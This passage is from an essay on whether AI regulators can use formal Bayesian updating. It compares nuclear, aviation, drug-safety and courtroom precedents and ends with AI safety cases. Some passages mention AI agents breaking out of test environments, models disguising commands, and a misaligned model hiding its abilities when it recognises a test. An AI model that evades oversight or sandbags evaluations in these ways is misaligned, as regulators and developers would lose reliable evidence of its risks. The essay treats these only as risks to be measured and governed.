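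An official would also have to consider how well the trial represents the threat. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the researchers points out that 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although this might have helped them diagnose failed experiments. Real attackers might spend more time learning the tools and use them better. Developers also released four leading models during the trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that, on computer-based biology problems, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. This result and the trial's are compatible if models help much more with planning than with handling cells.

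Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and gave new estimates of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more. This difference is reasonable because an outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one and on accidents in professional laboratories.

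It is less clear that they responded to their own errors. The Forecasting Research Institute reports separately on the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, and six of them (40%) lowered their estimate of an outbreak. By subtraction, 20 of the other 50 lowered theirs, which is the same share. If the size of the surprise had driven the revisions, the less accurate group should have lowered its estimates more often. With so few people, the match could be chance, and even the better forecasters' predictions of the trial were mostly too high. But it suggests that some people treated the trial as general good news instead of asking how far the result was from their own predictions.

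One purpose of the first survey was to record in advance how different results would change the forecasts. The institute's published account doesn't compare those commitments with the changes people later made, so readers can't tell whether people kept to them. It gives median forecasts of an outbreak for imagined results of a repeat trial in 2026: 0.3% if about 5% of people with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. The new overall estimate of 0.2% is lower than all three. This pattern would be inconsistent in one person's forecasts, but it can occur in medians from many people, so it is only a hint that something went wrong.

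An earlier commitment to update was less successful. In the institute's previous biosecurity study, the median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists, which it had done by April 2025. The new panel, surveyed later that year, again gave a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The panels had different members, and some of the new forecasters may have thought the test mattered less than the first group had assumed. Still, the second figure gives no sign that forecasters made the fivefold increase implied by the first study.

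A regulator could hold experts to their conditional forecasts by keeping each expert's answers and returning them when the result arrives, together with the calculated posterior. METR's author proposes running such trials about twice a year, which would allow regular checks on whether the calculated figures or the experts' fresh judgements better predict the next result.

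## What happened when other safety regulators used formal probabilities?

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and medicines have for decades used calculated probabilities to make decisions such as whether to shut a reactor or ground an aircraft. Experiments and tournaments show how well people estimate probabilities, but participants don't have to make such decisions based on the results.

### A reactor study and its critics

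The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in 1975 and soon completed the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC counts as its first probabilistic risk assessment. Such an assessment lists the ways an accident could start and the safety systems that would have to fail for it to become a disaster, then multiplies the probabilities along each path. The study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

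Critics disputed the figures, and the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In 1978 the group endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

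Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. US power reactors had by then run for very roughly 450 reactor-years. The chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2% if the true rate was one per 20,000 reactor-years, and about 20% if it was ten times higher. The accident was therefore evidence for the higher rate, under which it was about nine times as likely, but a single accident can't establish a rate.

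The Three Mile Island accident nevertheless improved the method's reputation. The study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator error, both of which contributed to the accident. According to the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of the method. A risk model can evidently help find weak points even if its estimate of total risk is badly wrong.

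### From a broken generator to a colour

The Lewis group had also urged the NRC to analyse real events that might have led to accidents, and in 1979 the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts enter the failures that actually happened into a model of the plant and calculate the probability of core damage given those failures. They call an event a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

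The programme's first report, published in 1982, used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that severe core damage would occur once every 220 to 590 reactor-years, at least 30 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. A few events, including Three Mile Island, accounted for most of the estimated rate. The industry's safety institute replied that the estimate was far too high. Using real events had not settled the argument, because analysts still had to judge how close each one had come to disaster.

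Since 2000 the NRC has used similar arithmetic to grade what its inspectors find. The grade depends on how much a lapse raised the frequency of core damage over a year:

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The company corrects the problem under routine inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC adds an inspection |
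| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The NRC carries out a broader inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The NRC investigates the plant extensively and may issue orders |

As an invented example, suppose a model puts the frequency of core damage at 2 in 100,000 per year normally and 8 in 100,000 while a backup generator is broken. If the generator was broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the increase is

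(8 − 2) / 100,000 × 0.2 = 1.2 in 100,000

and the finding is Yellow. If it was broken for 30 days, the increase is about 0.5 in 100,000 and the finding is White. Often nobody knows when a standby generator failed, so analysts assume by convention that it was halfway between the last successful test and the discovery. The colour can therefore depend on how often the company tested it.

This calculation measures how much danger the fault caused, assuming the model is right. It does not test whether generators fail more often than the model assumes. Analysts revise those failure rates separately, using Bayesian methods and records from the whole industry.

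The colour is less automatic than the table suggests. The company can contest a preliminary colour, and a panel of NRC officials decides. The officials use qualitative criteria for findings that the models can't handle. But once the colour is final, the NRC's response largely follows from rules that it published in advance.

### Informing a decision or making it

A regulator taking a *risk-based* approach decides solely on the calculated risk estimate, while one taking a *risk-informed* approach also considers engineering rules, safety margins and experience. The NRC defined the terms this way in 1999 and rejected the risk-based approach. It had already taken the same position in its 1995 policy statement, although there it loosely called its own decisions "risk-based".

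The policy contrasts two ways of regulating. The traditional, deterministic way is to assume that certain things will go wrong, such as the failure of any single safety component, however reliable, and require every plant to withstand them. A probabilistic assessment covers more accidents, including those in which several components fail from one cause, and ranks them by importance. The NRC decided to use it more widely in a way that "complements" the traditional rules. It also kept its principle of defence in depth, under which safety never relies entirely on one element of a plant.

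In public comments on the draft, one commenter feared that the NRC would use probabilities mainly to relax its rules, and another feared that they would add a further layer of regulation. The final policy allows both uses but rules out some others. For instance, the NRC would not use its general safety goals to license a particular plant, or grade the severity of violations by calculation. It judged that companies' risk studies of their own plants were not yet a complete basis for decisions.

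The policy identifies human behaviour as a weak point of the models, especially operators who actively do the wrong thing and the influence of management. But it also argues that this uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, which affects traditional rules too, and that a probabilistic assessment often reveals the uncertainty. That is a good reason not to reject the numbers just because they are uncertain, but it doesn't make them accurate enough to decide a case alone.

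The policy has lasted. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found in *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) that the agency had not revised the policy since 1995, and Coyne (2024) describes continuing work on data and tools to extend the use of risk information.

A regulator that considers other factors can also tolerate a risk that appears too high by its own estimates. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The company wanted to keep running it until its planned refuelling. The NRC let it run until mid-February, partly because of a risk estimate. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the vessel's lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the coolant.

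The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's estimate was flawed and understated the risk. Even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted, so a strict risk-based rule would have closed the plant sooner. The NRC later graded the finding Red and, in its precursor analysis, estimated the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. By then its analysts knew about the cavity, while the earlier estimate had concerned cracked nozzles.

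### Fifteen crashes on paper

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, issued an emergency directive on 7 November, as FlightGlobal reports. The directive restated what pilots should do if the aircraft's trim system moved by itself.

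On 3 December the FAA prepared a formal risk analysis. The National Academies explain that the agency first reviews a safety problem quickly and qualitatively, and acts at once if the problem is urgent. The formal analysis then helps the FAA decide whether to make a correction mandatory and which corrections to prioritize.

The FAA's 737 MAX analysis projected 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The analysis assumed the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft. Sources differ on the fleet's life. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* gives 30 years, which would mean a fatal crash about every two years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*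 (2019) gives 45 years.

The accounts also differ on whether the projection accounted for the emergency directive. Marco Eagle describes the projection as the outcome if nobody made any improvements after the first crash. The House Transportation Committee reports that the FAA expected more than 15 crashes even with the directive in force. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) supports the committee's version, since it reports that the FAA concluded 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds.

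The crash estimate depends as much on that assumption about crews as on any other input. If one crew in 100 fails, 15.4 crashes correspond to about 1,540 faults over the fleet's life, and the same faults would cause 154 crashes if one crew in ten failed. The committee thought the FAA's one-in-100 figure was far too optimistic, because one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

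It is not clear how the FAA arrived at one in 100. The Columbian quotes Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer who chose the same figure for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots for estimates, got hugely varying answers and settled on one in 100 as reasonable. He said the process "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

The first accident was evidence about how often crews would fail to handle the fault. On the day before the crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, so the known record was one failure in two. Suppose an analyst had started with a failure rate of one in 100, held with as much confidence as 100 earlier cases would justify. The new estimate would be (1 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 2%, and the projection would double to about 30 crashes. With only ten cases' worth of confidence, the estimate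 would be (0.1 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 9%, and the projection would rise to about 140. Both calculations are too pessimistic in one respect, because pilots had since received the directive. They still show that the projection of 15.4 crashes was much less certain than its precision implies.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA has to issue at least a directive when the projected number of crashes exceeds 0.02. The projection for the MAX was 770 times that limit, but the agency had already issued a directive. The rule required nothing further, and it set no threshold for grounding a fleet.

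In written answers published by the House Transportation Committee (2020), the FAA described the analysis as "not the FAA's sole decision-making tool". By the time it issued the directive, the FAA had decided that Boeing must also change the design, and work on the change was under way before the analysis was finished. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Aerospace America reports that FAA administrator Steve Dickson later defended the decision by saying the agency had believed the directive was sufficient.

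A projected lifetime total of crashes is a poor guide to whether an aircraft should fly for another eight months. On the committee's figures, the projection amounts to one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The growing fleet would have flown about 250 aircraft-years from December to July, so the chance of a crash before the fix was a little under 3%. This may explain why 15 projected crashes caused less alarm than one might expect. If one crew in ten failed, however, the chance of a crash in that period was nearly 25%.

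The evidence about who saw the analysis is incomplete. The FAA stated in its answers that a review board in its Seattle office considered the analysis on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February, with a Boeing safety engineer present as an observer. On 13 February the Seattle office's manager met Boeing's chief project engineer for the aircraft to sign a schedule of corrections based on the analysis.

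The next day Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two leaders of the House Transportation Committee. According to the committee, he and other FAA officials described the crash as a "one-off". He later told the committee's investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. The FAA would not tell the committee which other senior officials had known about it.

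Less than a month after that briefing, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the first and the second. The FAA grounded the fleet only after the second crash. Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash between the analysis and the day of the second accident was about 1%, but it was about 10% if one crew in ten failed. The second accident was therefore strong evidence that the agency had overestimated pilots.

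Critics fault the FAA both for how it acted on its risk estimates and for the quality of those estimates. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, objected that the agency let the aircraft fly despite an alarming estimate. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. Congress then ordered an expert review by the National Academies, which focused on the quality of the numbers. The Columbian reports that the FAA refused to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers.

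The reviewers recommended testing how much a result changes when the inputs vary, measuring how crews really perform, and having outsiders check the analysis after serious incidents. They suggested the NRC's methods as a model. They found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in its own method and no regular training in it.

Both complaints seem justified. A more realistic figure for pilots would have made the estimated risk over the next few months much higher. But a better figure might have changed little if it had reached only the Seattle office, because the power to ground the fleet belonged to the FAA's administrator.

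### Screening reports about medicines

Drug regulators use Bayesian methods for the more modest purpose of deciding what to investigate first. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to databases such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the World Health Organization, which hold tens of millions of reports. Nobody can examine every combination of drug and reaction, so software flags those that appear more often than expected.

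Suppose a database has a million reports, of which 1,000 mention a certain drug and 100 mention liver failure. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 0.1 reports to mention both (1,000 × 100 / 1,000,000). If three do, the ratio of actual to expected reports is 30. Even a ratio this high could easily be a coincidence when it is based on only three reports. The chance of at least three when 0.1 are expected is about 1 in 6,500, so in a database with 100,000 such combinations, about 15 would have three or more reports by chance.

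Shrinkage reduces these false alarms by pulling each ratio towards a prior. With a Gamma(2, 2) prior, the computer behaves as if it had already seen two reports where it expected two. It adds these to the real counts:

| Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Calculation | Shrunk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | (2 + 3) / (2 + 0.1) | 2.4 |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | (2 + 300) / (2 + 10) | 25 |

The prior dominates the estimate when there are only three reports but barely affects it when there are 300. A common rule is to flag a combination only when the probability that its true ratio exceeds two is at least 95%. With this prior, the 95% lower limits are about 0.9 for the combination with three reports and 23 for the one with 300, so the rule flags only the latter.

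The FDA adopted a version that the statistician William DuMouchel published in 1999. It uses all the combinations in the database to estimate how much their true ratios vary, and bases a more elaborate prior on that estimate.

A flag starts an investigation. Assessors remove duplicate reports and check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient came off it and returned when the patient took it again. They consider whether the illness being treated could have caused the reaction and whether the drug plausibly could. They may then commission a study that uses medical records to compare people who took the drug with people who did not. Depending on the result, the regulator may do nothing, add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

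Marie Lindquist and colleagues tested a related Bayesian method on old WHO data in 2000. Of the new drug-reaction combinations it flagged, 44% were later listed in standard reference books, compared with 15% of those it did not flag. A false alarm rate of more than half would be intolerable if each flag removed a drug from sale, but it is reasonable when a flag only takes some of an assessor's time. The reference books are an imperfect test because they may omit real side effects. Later comparisons of screening formulas found that the threshold usually matters more than the choice of formula.

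Shrinkage also delays the flag when three early reports are the first sign of a real danger. The European Medicines Agency partly solves this with a list of serious reactions that medicines often cause. Assessors look at reports of these reactions even when the statistics show nothing unusual.

### A vaccine that the count did not condemn

In 1998 the US approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By the following July, officials had received reports of 11 infants who developed a bowel blockage within a week of vaccination. They calculated from the condition's usual frequency and the number of doses given that 14 to 16 such cases would have happened by chance. With 15 expected, the same Gamma prior gives (2 + 11) / (2 + 15), or about 0.8, so on these numbers the vaccine looked harmless.

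Officials nevertheless recommended suspending its use, because they knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see. If doctors had reported a quarter of the cases, 11 reports would have meant 44 cases, about three times the expected number. A study of hospital records then found that the risk was more than 20 times higher than normal in the two weeks after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

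The screening method calculates the expected number of reports from other reports in the same database, so it largely avoids the mistake of comparing incomplete reports with a complete estimate of cases. The comparison still works if doctors underreport side effects equally for all vaccines, but not if publicity leads people to report one product more than others. Reporting on AI has had a similar problem since the Hugging Face break-in prompted developers to search their records.

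### How similar is AI?

| | Nuclear plants | 737 MAX | Medicines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Event counts* | Typically several precursors a year in the US | One crash before the analysis | Tens of millions of reports | Dozens of well-documented cases |
| *Stability of the system* | Plants run for decades | One design, with a software fix pending | A drug's active ingredient stays the same | New models every few months |
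| *Knowledge of mechanism* | Good for equipment, weaker for people | Good within weeks of the crash | Varies, but researchers can test it | Poor for the model's own behaviour |
| *Exposure data* | Operating hours | Flights | Prescriptions and medical records | Usage logs, mostly private |
| *Adversaries* | Separate security rules | None | None, as a rule | Misusers, and possibly the model |

AI's event counts are closer to aviation's than to medicine's. The 44 cases that METR documented are too few to provide a prior for each type of misbehaviour by each model. But a screening method could be useful if regulators set up a shared database of test results. A computer could flag a model that disguises its commands more often than similar models do, and human assessors would then read that model's transcripts first.

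Ten years of records on a type of generator are good evidence of how that type will perform next year, but a developer may replace a language model within months.

The difference in mechanism is more serious. An NRC analyst can list the components that must fail before a core melts, because engineers designed them. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no blueprint of an AI model, because its internal structure results from training. An analyst therefore can't list all the ways it might misbehave. She can still apply the precursor method to the safeguards people designed around it, such as network controls, passwords and monitoring. After a breakout, she could estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

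A review of five industries found that each combines probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to provide for AI because the models are opaque, which limits how far an AI regulator can copy the NRC. If a nuclear risk estimate is wrong, the plant still has to satisfy engineering rules that don't depend on the estimate. An AI regulator has fewer such rules to fall back on.

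Human performance is a weak point in all of these risk estimates. The NRC had trouble modelling operators, and the FAA overestimated pilots. AI risk estimates often assume that staff will notice a misbehaving agent in time to stop it. That assumption calls for caution, since Anthropic overlooked one of the summer's break-ins for about three months. A regulator could ask developers to test it with surprise drills and report how many simulated breakouts their staff miss.

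Figures on exposure are the easiest missing data to get. Airlines count flights and nuclear companies count operating hours, and AI developers would mostly have to share usage figures they now keep private.

Nobody was trying to make a sensor fail on the 737 MAX, but nuclear plants must prepare for deliberate attacks. The NRC specifies the kind of attack that a plant must be able to defeat, including the attackers' weapons and skills, and tests the guards in mock assaults, rather than relying on an estimated probability of attack. An AI regulator could treat deliberate misuse similarly, by specifying the budget and expertise of an attacker that the filters must withstand. A misaligned model is harder to handle this way, because it may behave well whenever it recognises a test.

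## Do formal methods displace judgement?

Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, complained that a risk calculation made something qualitative look quantitative. Critics of formal methods also say that relying on a formula takes decisions away from the people responsible for them, leaves out whatever nobody can count and gives citizens no reasons they can examine. It helps to consider these objections separately, because answering one can strengthen another. For example, publishing a detailed calculation gives citizens more to examine but may also make a guess look more scientific.

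### Bayes' theorem in the jury room

An English jury convicted Denis Adams of rape in January 1995, Times Higher Education reports. His DNA matched semen from the victim, and the prosecution put the probability of a chance match at 1 in 200 million. The defence thought 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, was more appropriate. Most of the other evidence favoured Adams. He was 37, but the victim had described a man of 20 to 25, and she did not pick him out of a line-up. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi, which the prosecution did not challenge.

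The defence suggested that the jurors combine all this evidence using Bayes' theorem. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, give the illustrative figures that the jury heard:

| Evidence | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Effect on the odds of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | | 1 to 200,000 |
| DNA match (defence's figure) | 1 | 1 in 20 million | Multiply by 20 million |
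| Description and line-up | 0.1 | 0.9 | Divide by 9 |
| Alibi | 0.25 | 0.5 | Divide by 2 |

These figures give odds of about 5.6 to 1 in favour of guilt, or a probability of 85%. The prosecution's DNA figure would raise the probability to 98%, and the defence's lowest figure would cut it to 36%. Whatever its faults, the calculation shows how much depended on the experts' disagreement about DNA.

In *Regina v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal allowed Adams' appeal and rejected the use of Bayes' theorem to weigh the evidence. It held that jurors should apply their common sense and knowledge of the world to the evidence as a whole, and that applying a formula to each item intruded on their task. It also raised the practical objection that jurors who broadly agreed about the strength of some evidence might still choose different numbers for it, and an average would represent nobody's view. At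 the retrial, a second jury heard about Bayes' theorem and also convicted. The Court of Appeal upheld that conviction but called such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment".

The 1996 remarks were not binding, according to The Open University, because neither side had raised the issue in the appeal. The court also accepted some uses of numbers. Later that year, in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which involved a different Adams, it set out how a judge should explain DNA evidence. The jury hears a number for the scientific evidence and learns that the defendant belongs to a small group of men who share the DNA characteristics. It then makes a holistic judgement, based on all the evidence, about whether he left the stain.

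The law professor Laurence Tribe had opposed the use of Bayes' theorem in trials 25 years earlier. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), he argued that jurors can't both state a probability of guilt early in a trial and suspend judgement until they have heard the defence. But he accepted that a professional body with the skill and time to learn the methods could overcome some of the distortions he feared.

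An expert regulator is closer to that professional body than to a jury. It faces similar questions repeatedly and can order more tests, publish its reasons or change its mind later. Suppose one juror in the Adams case had thought the identification evidence three times as likely if he was innocent, and another 27 times. They would have put the probability of guilt at 94% and 65% respectively, using the defence's DNA figure. A regulator facing a similar disagreement can report both results and say whether its decision would be the same under either, which is better than averaging them.

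The comparison with a jury fits better when a regulator punishes someone. A developer accused of hiding a breakout is entitled to a finding about its own conduct. If 60% of developers hide breakouts, the regulator may sensibly use that figure as a prior when planning inspections, but it would be unfair to count it towards a fine. The regulator does not need to find anyone at fault to suspend access to a model while testers examine it.

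The court's concern about who should decide also applies when the law assigns a decision to a minister or a board, because an automatic trigger would hand that decision to whoever chose its inputs. The US nuclear regulator avoids this by treating its risk calculations as one consideration among several.

### What the calculation leaves out

Tribe called another danger the dwarfing of soft variables and summed it up as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." His example came from Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who had proposed that jurors use Bayes' theorem. A man is on trial for stabbing his girlfriend to death, and the knife has a palm print like his, of a type found in one person in 1,000. By their calculation, a juror who had thought him 25% likely to be the killer should now be 99.7% sure.

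Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that the killer would certainly leave a print and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. Tribe pointed out that a killer may wear gloves, and that someone may have used the defendant's own knife to frame him. If there is a 10% chance that a guilty man would leave no matching print, and a 10% chance that an innocent defendant was framed, the likelihood ratio drops from 1,000 to about 9, and the juror should be only 75% sure of guilt.

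An official could make the same mistake with a clean test result. Suppose she thinks it 25% likely that a model can plan a serious attack. The test detects this ability in 99% of models that have it and never reports it in models that lack it. A clean result lowers her probability to 0.3%. But if there is a 10% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and hide its ability, her probability should be 3.5%, about ten times higher.

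Tribe used Bayes' theorem to find the error in the palm-print calculation. He acknowledged that mathematics was useful for revealing the size of such distortions, but said he objected to its formal use at trial. He also warned that quantifying some factors and leaving the rest to impression may cause more mistakes than quantifying none. That is a good reason for the official not to report 0.3% with a footnote about concealment. However, she does not need a precise estimate of the chance of concealment. In this example, any chance above about 2% puts the answer above 1%, so if her decision depends on whether the answer exceeds 1%, she only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that level of about 2%.

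Formal updating won't help with factors that an official never thinks to include. Tribe expected numbers to draw jurors towards questions such as who held the knife and away from what that person intended. For AI, tests produce many scores for ability, few for a model's tendencies, and none for whether managers listen to staff who report problems. An official who updates only on scores may therefore get a precise answer to the least useful question. No formula can review the list of hypotheses, so someone has to do that separately from the arithmetic.

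### How officials respond to numbers

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numerical probabilities for fear that readers would mistake guesses for measurements. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

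In one experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local security forces. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the intelligence estimates as words, such as "likely", or as numbers, such as 65%. Participants then rated their support for the action, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, they should make people more willing to act and less willing to wait.

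| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 |

Numbers did not increase support for acting in any group, and they made two of the three groups more cautious. In the second group of officials, average support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. This is fairly good evidence against the fear that percentages make people reckless.

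The study by Friedman and colleagues does not show that readers give a number only the weight it deserves. Every version of the scenarios stated that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning that often disappears when someone quotes a figure. The researchers also don't know whether readers were cautious because they thought harder about risk or because they disliked basing decisions on numbers. The difference matters for a regulator because, if the proposed action is to suspend a dangerous model, reluctance to act would leave the model in use.

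In the other experiment, participants made the estimates themselves. They answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or a set of seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than officials who used phrases. Their estimates were on average 26 percentage points from an even chance, compared with 19 for the others, and this overconfidence accounted for the difference in accuracy.

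The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had to convert phrases into numbers to score them. Two other conversions reduced the gap to 6% and 8%. Most of it came from the weakest participants. Without the worst quarter of officials it was 5%, and among the better half there was no significant difference. This fits the earlier finding that skilled forecasters' estimates lose accuracy when rounded to verbal categories. Numbers seem to suit people who have learned to use them, and learning may not take long. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

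Readers can't tell from an estimator's training how good the basis for an estimate is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates the probability that a judgement is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. An official might say 10% because agents broke out in 100 of 1,000 test runs, or because three colleagues guessed between 1% and 30%. A few more test runs would barely change the first estimate, but a single good study could overturn the second. The official should therefore report the basis and the range of reasonable opinion next to the number.

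Readers also attach their own meanings to numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist whose estimate was about a thousandth of that. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. That can happen, but everyone could at least see what Khan meant, and nobody would have noticed the disagreement if she had said "low".

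### Reasons that citizens can examine

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also object to extinction forecasts on grounds of legitimacy. A government that restricts people because of a forecast owes them an explanation, which it can only get from the forecaster, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for an explanation is greatest when a policy imposes heavy and uneven burdens. A restriction on releasing open models, for instance, would mainly hurt the people and companies who stand to benefit from them.

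Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only to public policy. They don't object to companies or academics using the same forecasts, and they accept that less drastic policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, need less justification.

There is a strong argument against acting on a bare number. If a government banned open models because a panel's median estimate of extinction was 3%, it would have little to say to a developer who asked why the figure was not 0.3%. But a verbal verdict such as "experts consider the risk serious" may conceal the same guess, and it gives the developer even less to dispute. The argument therefore favours stating reasons, and formal updating can help with that. A regulator could explain that it suspended a model because agents took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 test runs, and publish its prior and likelihood ratio. The developer could reply that the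 test was unrealistic or the ratio too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough. An estimate of the risk of breakouts during testing might meet that standard now. An estimate of extinction risk might still rest on little more than forecasters' hunches, even if they were equally open about their process.

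The harder disagreement is about who must justify their position. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on people who want restrictions, so they set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. This is a sensible presumption when the risk falls only on those who choose to take it. But a released model can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, and they can ask how the government knows the danger is small. If no estimate is acceptable to every reasonable person, permitting the release relies on a controversial belief, just as forbidding it does.

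Public explanation also has limits, because some inputs will be company secrets or details that would help an attacker. A court or a parliamentary committee could examine these in private, but most citizens would then have to trust its conclusion.

### Working backwards from the answer

Defenders of formal methods answer most of these objections by pointing out that people still use judgement to choose the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihood ratios. But an official who wants a particular answer can therefore choose inputs that produce it.

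Suppose policy requires her to suspend a model once the probability of a dangerous capability reaches 30%, and she would prefer not to. Three reports have arrived from unrelated sources:

| | Honest inputs | Inputs chosen to avoid suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio, report 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio, report 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Likelihood ratio, report 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
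| Posterior | 75% | 29% |

No single change would shock anyone, but together the changes reverse the decision. In the 1970s, a few CIA analysts did much the same by picking ratings that gave the probability they wanted.

An official can manipulate the result more easily when she reports in words, since she need only write that the reports do not change her assessment. Numbers, however, leave evidence of manipulation. If she had recorded the 20% prior before the reports arrived, she could stay below the 30% threshold only by giving the three reports an average likelihood ratio of less than 1.2. A reviewer could then ask why she had given a similar report a ratio of 4 in the spring. Manipulation would be harder still if a second person estimated the ratios without knowing the prior or the threshold.

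Two trials that Tribe describes show that such evidence is useful only if someone competent examines it. In 1968 the California Supreme Court overturned Malcolm Collins's robbery conviction. A jury had found him and his wife guilty after the prosecutor claimed that only one couple in 12 million would match the witnesses' description. He had multiplied six probabilities, such as one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. He had no data for any of them, and several overlapped. Because the inputs were explicit, the court could refute them one by one. It also showed that, even if the figure was right, there was a 41% chance that at least one more couple among 12 million would match.

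At the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French army officer accused of treason, a prosecution witness calculated a probability of 0.0016 for four coincidences between words in an incriminating document. That is the chance of four matches in four attempts, but the witness had found four among 26 letters, where chance alone would usually produce at least four. According to a historian of the affair whom Tribe cites, neither the defence counsel nor the government's representative understood the mathematics, and its scientific language impressed the judges who convicted Dreyfus. Mathematicians exposed the errors several years later. A regulator without an independent reviewer could easily miss a similar error, even if it publishes its inputs.

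### Safety cases

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use for one purpose in one setting. It falls between a formula and an unexplained verdict, because it makes the reasoning explicit without requiring a probability for every step. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to fields such as aviation, cars and healthcare.

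A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with an argument and evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sketches one for an advanced AI system. Its main claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. This is supported by claims about two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, which are supported in turn by controls that apply during development, at release and afterwards. A safety case can also include factors that nobody can quantify, such as whether staff feel able to stop a release.

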